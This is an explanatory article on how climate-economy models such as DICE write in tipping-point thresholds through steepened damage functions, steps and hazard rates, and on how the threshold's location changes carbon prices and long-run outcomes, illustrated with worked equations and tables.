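# Tipping points in climate-economy models: how thresholds are written in, and how their location changes long-run outcomes

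## How carbon, temperature and output are linked in climate-economy models

Climate-economy models combine a model of the world economy with a simple model of the climate. Economists use them to estimate what a ton of carbon dioxide costs society and how fast emissions should fall. In the standard versions, climate change is smooth, so a little more carbon causes a little more warming, which reduces economic output a little more. But climate scientists think some parts of the climate system, such as ice sheets and ocean currents, may change abruptly or irreversibly once warming passes a critical level. Economists have therefore added threshold terms to the models. The predictions and recommendations then depend on where the modeller places the threshold, how certain its location is, and what happens when the world crosses it.

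Most of this work builds on DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. DICE is an integrated assessment model (IAM), which joins an economy to a simple climate to compare climate policies. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents DICE-2023, which *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) lists as the most recent version. Most of the numerical coefficients below come from Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), the working paper that preceded the 2024 paper and has the same title.

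### From output to warming and back

DICE has a single world economy that makes a single good, and it moves forward in steps of five years from 2020. World output Q in period t is

Q(t) = [1 − Λ(t)] · [1 − Ω(t)] · A(t) · K(t)^0.3 · L(t)^0.7

K is the stock of capital, L is population and A is productivity. The modeller fixes the paths of population and productivity in advance. Ω is the share of output that climate damage destroys, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. People consume part of what remains and invest the rest, which adds to capital in the next period.

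Production causes emissions:

E(t) = [σ(t) · Y(t) + E_land(t)] · [1 − μ(t)]

Y is output before the two deductions, σ is the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of output without climate policy, and E_land is the carbon dioxide from land use. The control rate μ is the share of emissions that policy avoids. Its cost, as a share of output, is Λ = θ₁μ^2.6, where θ₁ is the cost of eliminating all emissions. Because of the exponent, the last cuts cost far more than the first. Eliminating all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 11% of output, and eliminating half under 2%. By 2100, the cost of eliminating all emissions falls to 2.7% of output.

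What remains of the emissions enters the atmosphere. DICE-2023 divides each period's emissions among four notional reservoirs, R₁ to R₄, which drain at different speeds:

R_i(t+1) = R_i(t) + ξ_i · E(t) − R_i(t) / [α(t) · τ_i]

M(t) = M(1765) + R₁(t) + R₂(t) + R₃(t) + R₄(t)

M is the atmospheric carbon stock, ξ_i is the fraction of emissions that goes to reservoir i, and τ_i sets how slowly that reservoir empties. The factor α grows as the land and ocean fill with carbon and as the world warms, so later tons stay in the air longer than earlier ones. Detailed carbon-cycle models show the same pattern. A century after a sudden release of 100 billion tons of carbon, 30% of it is still in the atmosphere, compared with 70% for a release of 5,000 billion tons. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their simplified version tracks the very large releases poorly.

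The carbon stock traps heat. Radiative forcing F is the extra heat, in watts per square metre:

F(t) = 3.93 · log₂[M(t) / 588] + forcing from other gases and sources

The number 588 is the pre-industrial stock of carbon in billions of tons. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the stock adds the same 3.93 watts, so an extra ton traps less heat when the stock is already large. The first 588 billion tons added to the pre-industrial stock contribute 3.93 watts, and the next 588 billion contribute only 2.3.

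Temperature follows with a delay, because the ocean takes time to warm. DICE adds up two components, each of which moves part of the way towards its final value in every step:

T_j(t+1) = T_j(t) · e^(−5/d_j) + q_j · F(t+1) · [1 − e^(−5/d_j)]

T(t) = T₁(t) + T₂(t)

The slow component represents the deep ocean and has a lag d₁ of 236 years and a strength q₁ of 0.324. The fast one represents the upper ocean and has a lag of 4.07 years and a strength of 0.44. The two strengths set the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, at 3.93 × (0.324 + 0.44) = 3.0 °C. This matches the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose likely range, Cai notes, is 2.5 to 4 °C. If atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled overnight and stayed at that level, these equations would give 1.8 °C of warming after twenty years and 2.2 °C after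 a century. The last 0.8 °C would take many centuries more.

The damage function closes the loop by turning warming into a lost share of output:

Ω(t) = 0.003467 · T(t)²

| Warming since 1765 | Output lost | Further loss from the next 0.1 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 0.14 percentage points |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 0.21 percentage points |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 0.42 percentage points |

The coefficient combines three estimates of lost output at 3 °C of warming: 1.62% from a survey of published damage studies, 0.5% from a judgment-based allowance for omitted impacts, and 1% from a 2021 study of tipping points by Simon Dietz and co-authors. DICE-2023 therefore represents tipping points only as a somewhat steeper parabola. They account for a loss of 0.4% of output at 2 °C and 4% at 6 °C, with no jump in between. Barrage and Nordhaus attach what they call a "warning label" to the equation. They calibrated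 it for warming of 1 to 4 °C, so the 6 °C figure is an extrapolation, and they note that a quadratic curve does not reflect concerns about further threshold damages. Other modellers have replaced the parabola with curves that steepen past a chosen temperature.

### The planner, the social cost of carbon and the optimal tax

DICE also has a planner, an imaginary decision-maker for the whole world who chooses how much to save and how far to cut emissions in every period. The planner's aim is to make discounted welfare W as large as possible:

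W = Σ L(t) · [c(t)^(1−φ) / (1−φ)] · Π(t)

Here c is consumption per person. The parameter φ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer, and the discount factor Π gives later periods less weight. In DICE-2023 the resulting discount rate on goods starts at about 4.5% a year and then declines. Cutting emissions lowers consumption now but raises it later by reducing damages, and the planner weighs the loss against the gain.

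The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the present value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. To find it, one adds a ton in year t, follows it through the stock, the forcing, the temperature and the damages, and discounts the lost consumption back to year t. Formally,

SCC(t) = − [∂W/∂E(t)] / [∂W/∂C(t)]

The numerator of the social cost of carbon (SCC) is the change in welfare from one more ton of emissions. The denominator, the welfare value of one more dollar of total consumption C, converts that change into money. The SCC can be calculated on any path, including one with bad policy. For 2020, in 2019 dollars, Barrage and Nordhaus find $66 per ton if current policies continue and $50 on the optimal path, where future damages are smaller. The discount rate changes the figure much more. A constant rate of 5% gives $32 per ton, and 1% gives $485.

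The optimal carbon tax is the tax path that maximises W. Firms that face a carbon tax reduce emissions until avoiding one more ton would cost them more than paying the tax. In DICE, the cost of the last ton avoided is θ₁θ₂μ^(θ₂−1)/σ, where θ₂ is the exponent in the abatement cost. Cai explains that this cost should equal the SCC on the optimal path, provided the control rate is not at its upper or lower limit. A lower tax would leave out some cuts that cost less than the harm they prevent, while a higher tax would lead firms to make some that cost more.

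### Why nothing abrupt can happen in this model

In the carbon equations, human emissions (E) are the only inflow. If E is zero, every reservoir that holds carbon shrinks, so warming alone cannot make the stock grow. Saturating sinks amplify warming, but only by slowing the removal of carbon that people have already emitted. The temperature equations have a single equilibrium for any given forcing. Damage depends only on the current temperature, so a world that warms to 3 °C and then cools to 2 °C loses 1.4% of output, the same as if it had never exceeded 2 °C.

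Warming on the optimal path reaches 2.6 °C in 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus say this exceeds the international 2 °C target because the model's damage function has no kink at 2 °C. They also ran the model with a temperature ceiling, which they interpret as a damage function with a sharp kink at the limit. A ceiling of 2 °C raises the 2020 SCC from $50 to $75. A ceiling of 1.5 °C raises it to $3,557, more than forty times the figure for 2 °C, because emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years. They regard that scenario as infeasible.

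### Tipping elements, thresholds and hysteresis

Timothy Lenton and co-authors gave the usual scientific definition of a tipping point in 2008. In the notation of *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), it is a critical value ρ_c of a control parameter, beyond which an infinitesimal push produces a significant change F̂ in the state of a system within an observation time T. A tipping element is a part of the climate system, at least roughly subcontinental in size, that has such a point. The threshold is ρ_c, the level of warming or carbon beyond which the element is committed to change. The definition doesn't fix F̂ or T, so how large and how fast a change must be to count is partly a matter of choice.

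One curve is enough to show the mechanism. Let x be the state of an ice sheet, with values near −1 meaning intact and values near +1 meaning gone, and let h be the push from warming. Suppose that x changes at the rate

dx/dt = h + x − x³

The system is in equilibrium where the right-hand side is zero. When h = 0, this happens at −1, 0 and +1. The equilibrium at 0 is unstable, so a system that starts below 0 moves to −1 and one that starts above 0 moves to +1. These two ranges of starting values are the basins of attraction of the two stable states. As h rises, the intact state and the unstable equilibrium move towards each other until they meet and vanish at h ≈ 0.385, which is called a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Above that value, only the melted state remains.

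| Push h | Resting state if the ice starts intact | Resting state if the ice starts melted |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| 0 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | +1.09 |
| 0.4 | +1.16 | +1.16 |

The intact ice barely responds between h = 0 and h = 0.2, but by h = 0.4 it is gone. Lowering h back to 0.2 or zero does not restore it, because the melted state is also stable at those values. The ice returns only once h drops below −0.385. This need to go back well past the point at which a change began in order to undo it is called hysteresis. DICE has no hysteresis, but the Greenland ice sheet probably does, because as it melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation in which, after a certain loss of ice in the south, full regrowth required greenhouse gas concentrations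 below pre-industrial levels and took tens of thousands of years.

Scientists disagree about which features a change must have to count as tipping. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, require self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. They test the feedback by its loop gain g, the further change that one unit of change causes after one trip round the loop. With g = 0.5, one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and the total settles at two units. With g = 0.9, it settles at ten. The change keeps itself going only when g reaches 1. By this definition, an amplifying feedback with a gain below 1 is not tipping, however much warming it adds. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023), from an international scientific assessment, uses a broader definition, in which change must become self-perpetuating beyond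 a threshold but need not be abrupt or irreversible.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues have medium confidence that permafrost can tip regionally, and medium confidence that it has no global tipping point. Thaw releases carbon in either case, so damage estimates have to include it. But a gradual release needs only another smooth term in the carbon equations, whereas a threshold needs a switch that turns on when warming passes it.

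### Three places to put a threshold

Many models define the tipping threshold by temperature. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) defines a tipping element by the rise in global mean temperature at which change becomes self-perpetuating, and Cai describes an extension of DICE in which tipping becomes possible only above a set temperature. Other models define the threshold by the atmospheric carbon stock. In *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth*, Keller, Bolker and Bradford (2004) studied a possible collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation that would begin at an uncertain level of carbon dioxide.

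A carbon threshold can be crossed long before the corresponding temperature threshold, because the climate takes time to reach the temperature that a given carbon level implies. In the DICE-2023 equations, with carbon dioxide as the only source of forcing, a stock of about 1,050 billion tons of carbon eventually produces 2.5 °C of warming. If the stock jumped from its pre-industrial level to twice that, 1,176 billion tons, it would cross a carbon threshold of 1,050 billion tons at once. Temperature would take about 220 years to cross a threshold of 2.5 °C, and a planner could use those years to bring the stock back down.

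A third option is to put the threshold in the element itself, for example in the carbon that forests and soils hold or in the remaining mass of an ice sheet. Warming then erodes that stock, and the change begins when the stock falls to the threshold, so the duration of the warming matters as well as its peak. A slow element can survive a brief overshoot, when warming exceeds the critical level and then falls back, because the stock does not have time to reach the threshold. A carbon or temperature threshold does not allow for this if crossing it triggers the change immediately.

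All three are also simplifications because tipping can depend on more than temperature. Whether the Amazon forest survives depends on temperature, rainfall, fire and deforestation together. Abrams and colleagues note that it might withstand 50% deforestation under some conditions and collapse at 20% under others. A single critical temperature is therefore valid only while the other conditions stay the same. Some systems also tip because conditions change too fast for them to keep up, without any fixed level being critical.

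### Models that optimise and models that simulate

DICE is an optimisation model whose planner has perfect foresight, as *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* stresses, and chooses today's savings and emission cuts in full knowledge of future costs and damages. Barrage and Nordhaus interpret this either as a stand-in for how competitive markets behave or as a way of ranking policies by the welfare they produce. Under both interpretations, a threshold changes behaviour before anyone reaches it. The planner raises the carbon tax decades ahead, or decides that avoiding the threshold costs too much and saves for the losses instead. Perfect foresight also requires the computer to search over whole paths at once, so the climate part of the model has to stay small.

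A world-system model simulates population, economy and environment together by fixed rules. The best known is World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. The user of such a model sets the rules and the starting point, then runs it to see how the system develops. Because no planner chooses policy, the model yields no optimal tax. Moving a threshold changes which long-run state the simulated world ends up in.

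*The Topology of Non-Linear Global Carbon Dynamics* (Anderies, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) models the carbon in land, ocean and air, without an economy. People remove a fixed fraction of the land's carbon in each unit of time, even as the forests thin out. At a removal rate of 0.3, a severe disturbance leaves the land with almost no living carbon for a long period, but it eventually recovers. At 0.5, the bare state is stable, so the land never recovers from a similar disturbance. The two paths are so close at first that it could take a very long time to tell them apart by measuring the carbon stocks.

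## Damage functions that steepen past a chosen temperature

The simplest way to put a threshold into a model like DICE is to change the damage function so that losses grow faster once warming passes a chosen level, while keeping the carbon and temperature equations the same. The modeller has to choose that temperature, how sharply damages steepen and how much output can be lost. Published damage functions range from a high power of temperature to a sudden jump at the threshold.

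### A higher power of temperature

The best-known version comes from the economist Martin Weitzman. In the 2007 edition of DICE, damages were quadratic and rose slowly. Warming of 10 °C cost 19% of output, and losing half of output took more than 20 °C. Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, thought these losses far too low and added a third term to the denominator:

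Ω(T) = 1 − 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

Weitzman added a term to the quadratic damage function and chose its scale and exponent so that the curve passes through two points, a loss of half of output at 6 °C and of 99% at 12 °C. The scale, 6.081 °C, sets where the new term becomes large, and the exponent sets how suddenly it does so. Doubling the warming multiplies the quadratic term by 4 and the new term by 108. The quadratic term is the larger of the two below about 3.7 °C. Other modellers usually cite the 2012 journal version of the paper.

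Dietz and Stern (2015), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damage and climate risk*, kept the exponent but made the coefficient on the new term sixteen times larger, so that half of output disappears at 4 °C. They argue that this may be no less plausible than the loss of about 4% that the quadratic curve gives at 4 °C, a temperature the world has probably not seen for at least 10 million years. With their coefficients, the three curves give these losses of output:

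| Warming | Quadratic | Half lost at 6 °C (Weitzman) | Half lost at 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.5% | 3.3% | 14% |
| 4 °C | 4.3% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 6 °C | 9.3% | 50% | 94% |

Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules*, wrote the steep term as (T/(2·TP))^6.754, where TP is a tipping point that drifts randomly over time. Setting TP to 3 °C gives almost exactly Weitzman's curve. When warming reaches TP, the steep term equals only 0.5^6.754, or about 1% of output, wherever TP lies. Catastrophic losses come at about twice that temperature. But lowering TP from 3 °C to 2 °C raises the steep term's loss at 3 °C of warming from about 1% of output to about 12%.

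### Steps, kinks and smooth bends

A step is closer to what most people mean by a threshold. In the form that Cai describes, the share of output that survives is

(1 − J) / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

where J is the share that tipping destroys. In the simplest case, J is zero below a threshold T* and jumps to a fixed value above it. The threshold sets when the loss arrives, and J sets its size. In the models Cai reviews, J switches on at a random date, with a probability that rises with temperature.

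With a kink, the loss itself doesn't jump, but its slope does:

Ω(T) = a·T² + b·max(T − T*, 0)

The parameter b is the extra share of output lost for each degree of warming above T*. With b = 0.05 and a threshold of 2 °C, warming of 3 °C reduces output by 5% on top of the ordinary damage. The temperature ceilings that Barrage and Nordhaus imposed on DICE correspond to an extremely large b.

Squaring the distance above the threshold removes the kink as well. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, a study of how the prospect of artificially cooling the planet affects carbon taxes and company values, used

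Ω(T) = 0.004394·T² + 0.005·max(T − 1.5, 0)²

The bend begins at 1.5 °C, and the coefficient of 0.005 sets its severity. The second term adds 0.1% of output to the loss at 2 °C, 1.1% at 3 °C, 3.1% at 4 °C and 10% at about 6 °C. The loss and its slope are both continuous, which is convenient because the social cost of carbon depends on the slope, and a step has no defined slope at the threshold. *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2023) also changes the curvature of damages, at a threshold between 1.5 and 2 °C. The planner in that model doesn't know exactly when the change will come or how severe it will be.

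### One loss at three thresholds

A small example shows how much depends on the location. Suppose that tipping permanently destroys 10% of output, and let P(t) be the highest warming the world has reached by year t. The loss is then

J(t) = 10% if P(t) ≥ T*, and zero otherwise

Using the highest warming so far, instead of current warming, makes the loss permanent. Consider a path with a carbon tax on which warming peaks at 2.7 °C, about the average level at which the best simple tax stabilises warming in the model of Kübler and colleagues. On a second path, without the tax, warming peaks at 3.3 °C. The smooth columns replace the step with

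J(t) = 10% / [1 + e^(−(P(t) − T*)/0.25)]

In this version, the loss is 1.2% of output half a degree below the threshold, half of its full value at the threshold, and 8.8% of output half a degree above it.

| Threshold | Step, peak 2.7 °C | Step, peak 3.3 °C | Smooth, peak 2.7 °C | Smooth, peak 3.3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| 3 °C | 0 | 10% | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| 4 °C | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

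On the path that peaks at 2.7 °C, only the threshold at 2 °C causes any loss under the step. The path never reaches the other two, so a modeller could move the threshold from 3 °C to 4 °C, or to 10 °C, without changing its results.

A threshold at 2 °C makes the future much poorer but gives little reason to prefer the taxed path, because the world crosses it either way and the tax can only delay the loss. The case for the tax is strongest with a threshold at 3 °C, which causes no loss on the taxed path, so the tax prevents a permanent loss of 10% of output. A threshold at 4 °C affects neither the forecast nor the choice between paths.

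The social cost of carbon on a single path follows a similar pattern. Suppose warming is rising by 0.025 °C a year when it passes 2 °C. Extra emissions that add 0.001 °C would make it reach 2 °C about two weeks earlier. If the threshold is 2 °C, those emissions cost an additional 10% of two weeks' output. If the threshold is 3 °C and warming peaks at 2.7 °C, they cause no additional loss from the step.

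Smoothing spreads the tax's effect across the three thresholds. The tax now saves 5.4% of output if the threshold is at 3 °C, and 0.5% if it is at 2 °C or 4 °C. Widening the bend from 0.25 to 1 °C changes the savings to 1.2% at 2 °C, 1.5% at 3 °C and 1.2% at 4 °C, so the threshold's location hardly matters. A modeller who smooths a threshold for computational reasons is therefore also making a claim about how sharp tipping is. Hartzmark and Shue's squared term is exactly zero below the threshold, so it spreads the loss only upwards, and a threshold above the peak temperature still has no effect.

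### Effects on emissions and the carbon price

Dietz and Stern tested steeper damages in the 2010 version of DICE, with its usual discounting. They also changed how the model's economy grows. In one version, part of the damage falls on the capital stock, and in the other, part falls on productivity, so a hot year reduces output in later years too. Only comparisons of damage curves within the same growth model isolate the effect of steepness. The table gives the optimal cut in emissions in 2015 and the carbon price, converted here to 2005 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

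| Damage curve | Damage to capital | Damage to productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 21.3%, $21 | 27.2%, $32 |
| Half lost at 6 °C | 23.5%, $25 | 29.0%, $36 |
| Half lost at 4 °C | 34.2%, $49 | 39.6%, $64 |

Standard DICE gives a cut of 15.8% and a price of $12. Weitzman's term raises the price by 20% in the capital model and 13% in the productivity model, less than changing the growth model does. Moving the half-loss point from 6 °C to 4 °C has a much larger effect and nearly doubles the price in the capital model.

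The reason is where the steep part of the curve lies relative to the warming path. Without emission controls, warming in these runs reaches about 3.5 °C in 2100. At that temperature the quadratic curve takes 3% of output, Weitzman's takes 6%, and the steepest takes 30%. Most of the extra damage from Weitzman's curve comes in the next century, so discounting shrinks its present value, but it still lowers forecast consumption substantially. In the capital model without emission controls, consumption per person in 2205 is 13.3 times its 2005 level with quadratic damages and 8.3 times with Weitzman's. With the steepest curve, it is around today's level or below.

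Steep damage curves raise the carbon price more when climate sensitivity is uncertain. When Dietz and Stern drew the sensitivity from a probability distribution, the 2015 price fell slightly under quadratic damages. It rose under both steep curves, because a few very hot outcomes dominated the average. With uncertain sensitivity, Weitzman's term raised the price by 44% in the capital model. Dietz and Stern advise caution about the highest figures, because DICE ignores the cost of changing the energy system quickly.

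*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) ranks the convexity of the damage function, or how strongly it curves upwards, among the most important determinants of the optimal carbon tax. But a more convex curve does not always mean a higher carbon price. *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change* (2022) fitted curves of different shapes to published damage estimates and found a social cost of carbon of $29 per ton of carbon for a straight line and $3 for an exponential. When both curves fit the same estimates, the more convex one puts more of its damage in the distant future, where discounting reduces it. Weitzman, and Dietz and Stern, instead added a term to the existing curve, raising damage at every temperature.

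### Who decides where the curve steepens

No data determine where these curves steepen. Weitzman described his anchor points of 6 °C and 12 °C as arbitrary and wrote that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations. His exponent of 6.754 is the value that makes the curve pass through the two points he chose, not a measurement.

Nordhaus has defended the plain quadratic by arguing that it fits the available estimates better than a linear or higher-order curve, according to The Week's *The deadly hidden risks within the most prominent economic model*. This argument is reasonable for mild warming but doesn't help much with thresholds, because most of the underlying studies cover warming of 2.5 to 3 °C, and Dietz and Stern note that there is no evidence on total impacts beyond that. A quadratic and a much steeper curve can agree over the studied range and still differ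 greatly at 5 °C.

Climate scientists have objected that economists set the threshold for catastrophe too high. Lenton and Ciscar (2013), in *Integrating tipping points into climate impact assessments*, found that economic models, and even critiques of them, mostly associated catastrophe with warming above 4 °C or even 8 °C. They argued that passing a tipping point could not be ruled out even below 2 °C, and that at least one had a significant probability of being passed this century with warming of 2 to 4 °C. In the example above, lowering the threshold in this way changes it from one that never binds to one that determines whether the tax is worthwhile.

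Economists and climate scientists have sometimes drawn opposite conclusions from the same research. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) quotes the DICE manual, which defended leaving out sharp thresholds as consistent with a 2008 survey of tipping elements by Lenton and co-authors. Nordhaus read the survey as finding no critical tipping element with a time horizon under 300 years until warming reached at least 3 °C. But Lenton and co-authors had named Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet as the greatest threats, and warned that at least five other elements could have a nearby tipping point.

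In some later models, damages start to steepen at a lower temperature, between 1.5 and 2 °C. This answers the objection about location, but modelers still choose how large the loss is. Hartzmark and Shue's curve steepens from 1.5 °C, yet its total loss at 4 °C is about 10% of output, almost the same as on Weitzman's curve.

### Reversible damage, known thresholds and easy tests

Damages on a bent curve, as on the plain parabola, depend only on current temperature. If the path that peaks at 2.7 °C later cools to 1.8 °C, the permanent step at 2 °C in the example still costs 10% of output, but a step that depends on current temperature costs nothing. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that their term does not include an irreversible tipped state. The omission matters because in their model countries reflect sunlight to hold warming at 2 °C while carbon keeps building up. As long as the cooling lasts,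 the threshold term stays at about 0.1% of output, however much carbon is in the air. Cooling to 1.5 °C would remove the term entirely, even though an ice sheet that had already begun an irreversible collapse would keep losing ice.

A planner with perfect foresight also learns nothing about damage at 2.1 °C from passing 2 °C safely, because it already knows the whole fixed curve. Even when Dietz and Stern make climate sensitivity uncertain, their planner chooses the whole path at the outset and never revises it. Kübler and colleagues let the tax respond to the current position of their drifting tipping point. In their model, a tax that depends only on cumulative emissions, with transfers that leave no generation worse off, raises welfare by 0.42%. Letting the tax also depend on the tipping point and on the carbon intensity of production raises the gain only to 0.45%. This is some evidence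 that a simple tax can do well without tracking the threshold, though the steep term in their damage function, as shown above, changes very gradually near the threshold.

The main defence of these curves is that their assumptions are easy to see and test. Weitzman argued that his formulas were simple enough for readers to substitute their own numbers or attach the formulas to other models. Dietz and Stern did this by changing one coefficient. Christopher Costello's own model had implied that avoiding climate change was worth remarkably little. When he re-ran it with Weitzman's damage and welfare functions, that value rose to about 95% of consumption.

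The effect of the steep curve depends heavily on the assumed discounting and risk aversion. In Weitzman's main example, greenhouse gases stabilise at the equivalent of 750 parts per million of carbon dioxide, climate sensitivity is uncertain, and all the damage arrives after 150 years. Avoiding that damage is worth 42% of consumption with the steep curve and almost nothing with the quadratic one. When Weitzman kept the steep curve but used Nordhaus's values for discounting and risk aversion, the 42% fell to about 1%.

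## Tipping as a random event: hazard rates and unknown thresholds

A planner who knows exactly where damages steepen can stop warming just short of that point. Nobody knows where that point is in the real climate, so many models make tipping uncertain, mainly in one of two ways. Some include a small chance of tipping in every year that the world stays warm. Others assume a fixed threshold at an unknown temperature, so tipping is a risk only when warming exceeds its previous maximum. The two approaches can give similar forecasts if warming continues, but very different ones if it stops at 2 °C, because only the first still includes a chance of tipping each year.

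In both, the uncertainty enters the planner's problem through the hazard rate h, the probability that tipping occurs in the next period if it has not occurred before. In simplified form, the planner's problem before tipping is

V₀(now) = max { u + β · [(1 − h) · V₀(next) + h · V₁(next)] }

Here u is the well-being people get from consumption today, and β is the discount factor. V₀ is total welfare from a given date onwards if the world has not tipped, and V₁ is the same total if it has. Higher emissions raise u now but can also raise h, which puts more weight on V₁, the worse future. The two approaches differ in how h depends on temperature.

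### A risk that lasts as long as the warmth

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, built DSICE, a version of DICE with yearly steps and random events. The probability of tipping in year t is

p(t) = 1 − exp(−λ · max(0, T(t) − T_low))

Tipping cannot begin at or below the temperature T_low, and λ sets how fast the risk rises above it. Cai and colleagues put T_low at 1 °C, roughly the warming at the time, and λ at 0.0035, with a range of 0.0025 to 0.0045. Each degree above 1 °C therefore adds about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly risk. The probability of spending n years at a constant temperature T without tipping is exp(−λ · n · (T − T_low)), so small yearly risks accumulate:

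| Constant warming | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 0.17% | 16% |
| 2 °C | 0.35% | 30% |
| 3 °C | 0.70% | 50% |
| 4 °C | 1.04% | 65% |

The annual risk at a given temperature does not fall over time. After a century at 2 °C without tipping, the chance of tipping in the following year is still 0.35%. If the world stays at 2 °C indefinitely, it will eventually tip, with even odds of doing so within about 200 years. Only cooling to 1 °C removes the risk. The start temperature, T_low, matters as much as λ. Raising T_low from 1 °C to 1.5 °C cuts the risk over a century at 2 °C from 30% to 16%, while varying λ across its whole range changes that risk from 22% to 36%.

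No study gives the yearly probability of tipping at a particular temperature, so Cai and colleagues estimated it from expert opinion. They averaged the probabilities that a 2010 review by Timothy Lenton gave for eight tipping elements, including Arctic summer sea ice, the Greenland ice sheet and the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). The average implied a 50% chance of tipping by 2100 if the world warmed by 4 °C after 2000. If that warming is linear, it averages 2 °C over the century, and the chance of tipping is 1 − exp(−λ · 100 · 2). Setting this to 50% gives λ = 0.0035. Cai still used the same formula for the yearly risk in the 2025 review.

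In another version of DSICE, much of the risk lies far in the future. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, used a rate of 0.0025 for each degree of warming since 2000, derived from a survey of experts on five tipping elements. The cumulative chance of tipping is about 2.5% by 2050, 13.5% by 2100 and 48% by 2200. A world that reaches 2100 without tipping still has about a 40% chance of tipping in the following century.

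A single tipping element can have a much lower hazard rate than the average element. *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (Cai, Brock and colleagues, 2019) used 0.00063 per degree for the AMOC and tied the risk to warming north of 30°N, which exceeds the global average. With 2 °C of northern warming, the risk of tipping is 6% per century, about a fifth of the DSICE figure for the average element.

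### A fixed threshold at an unknown temperature

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, assumed instead that the threshold is a definite temperature that the planner doesn't know. The planner's prior, the probability distribution that describes these beliefs, is uniform. Every temperature between the highest level reached so far and an upper bound T̄ is equally likely to be the threshold. While the world is at its record temperature, the hazard rate for the next period is

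h = (T(t+1) − T(t)) / (T̄ − T(t))

for warming up to T̄, and zero if temperature does not rise. The numerator is the stretch of temperature that the world is about to explore, and the denominator is everything still unexplored. Warming from 1.5 to 2.0 °C explores half a degree. If T̄ is 3 °C, there are 1.5 degrees left to explore, so the risk is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. With T̄ at 4.27 °C, the risk is 0.5/2.77, or 18%, and with T̄ at 9 °C it is 0.5/7.5, or 7%.

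When the temperature rises without causing tipping, the planner learns more about where the threshold lies. Suppose T̄ is 3 °C, warming stands at 1.5 °C, and the threshold is equally likely to lie in each of the three half-degree stretches between them. If the world reaches 2.0 °C without tipping, the planner can rule out the lowest stretch, and each of the other two now has a probability of one half. The average of the possible thresholds rises from 2.25 to 2.5 °C, which is good news. But the next half degree is more dangerous than the last one, because the probability of tipping within it is one half rather than one third.

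| Next half degree, if no tipping so far | T̄ = 3 °C | T̄ = 4.27 °C | T̄ = 9 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.0 °C | 33% | 18% | 7% |
| 2.0 to 2.5 °C | 50% | 22% | 7% |
| 2.5 to 3.0 °C | 100% | 28% | 8% |

If the modeller sets T̄, the highest possible threshold, at 9 °C, the planner learns very little from each safe step because so much of the range remains unexplored. Lowering T̄ to 3 °C makes disaster certain at the last step, but only because the modeller has ruled out any higher threshold.

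Lemoine and Traeger chose 4.27 °C as their main upper bound because it put the expected threshold, as seen from 2005, at 2.5 °C, which they considered consistent with the political goal of limiting warming to 2 °C. They also tested bounds from 3 to 9 °C. A high bound can also represent the possibility that no relevant threshold exists. Without any tipping risk, the best path in their model peaks at 3.33 °C, so a threshold above that level would make no difference. Under the main prior, the probability of such a threshold was 27% in 2005. They describe all such distributions as "guesstimates rather than objective probabilities". Their later published version of the study, *Watch Your Step* (2014), keeps the planner who learns by watching how the climate responds.

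### A century at 2 °C

The two approaches differ most clearly when warming stops. The table uses λ = 0.0035 and T_low = 1 °C for the continuing hazard. Each row assumes the world has not tipped before the stage begins.

| Stage | Continuing hazard | Unknown threshold, T̄ = 3 °C | Unknown threshold, T̄ = 4.27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming from 1.5 to 2.0 °C in 20 years | 5% | 33% | 18% |
| The same warming in 100 years | 23% | 33% | 18% |
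| A century at 2.0 °C | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| A century at 1.5 °C, after cooling from 2.0 °C | 16% | 0 | 0 |

If the world warms to 2 °C in 20 years and stays there for a century, the continuing hazard and the unknown threshold with T̄ at 3 °C both give a total risk of 33%. Most of the risk from the hazard comes after the world reaches 2 °C, while all of the risk from the unknown threshold has passed by then. The speed of warming doesn't affect the risk from an unknown threshold, which depends only on the peak temperature. With the hazard, slower warming between the same start and end points is riskier because the world spends more years above 1 °C.

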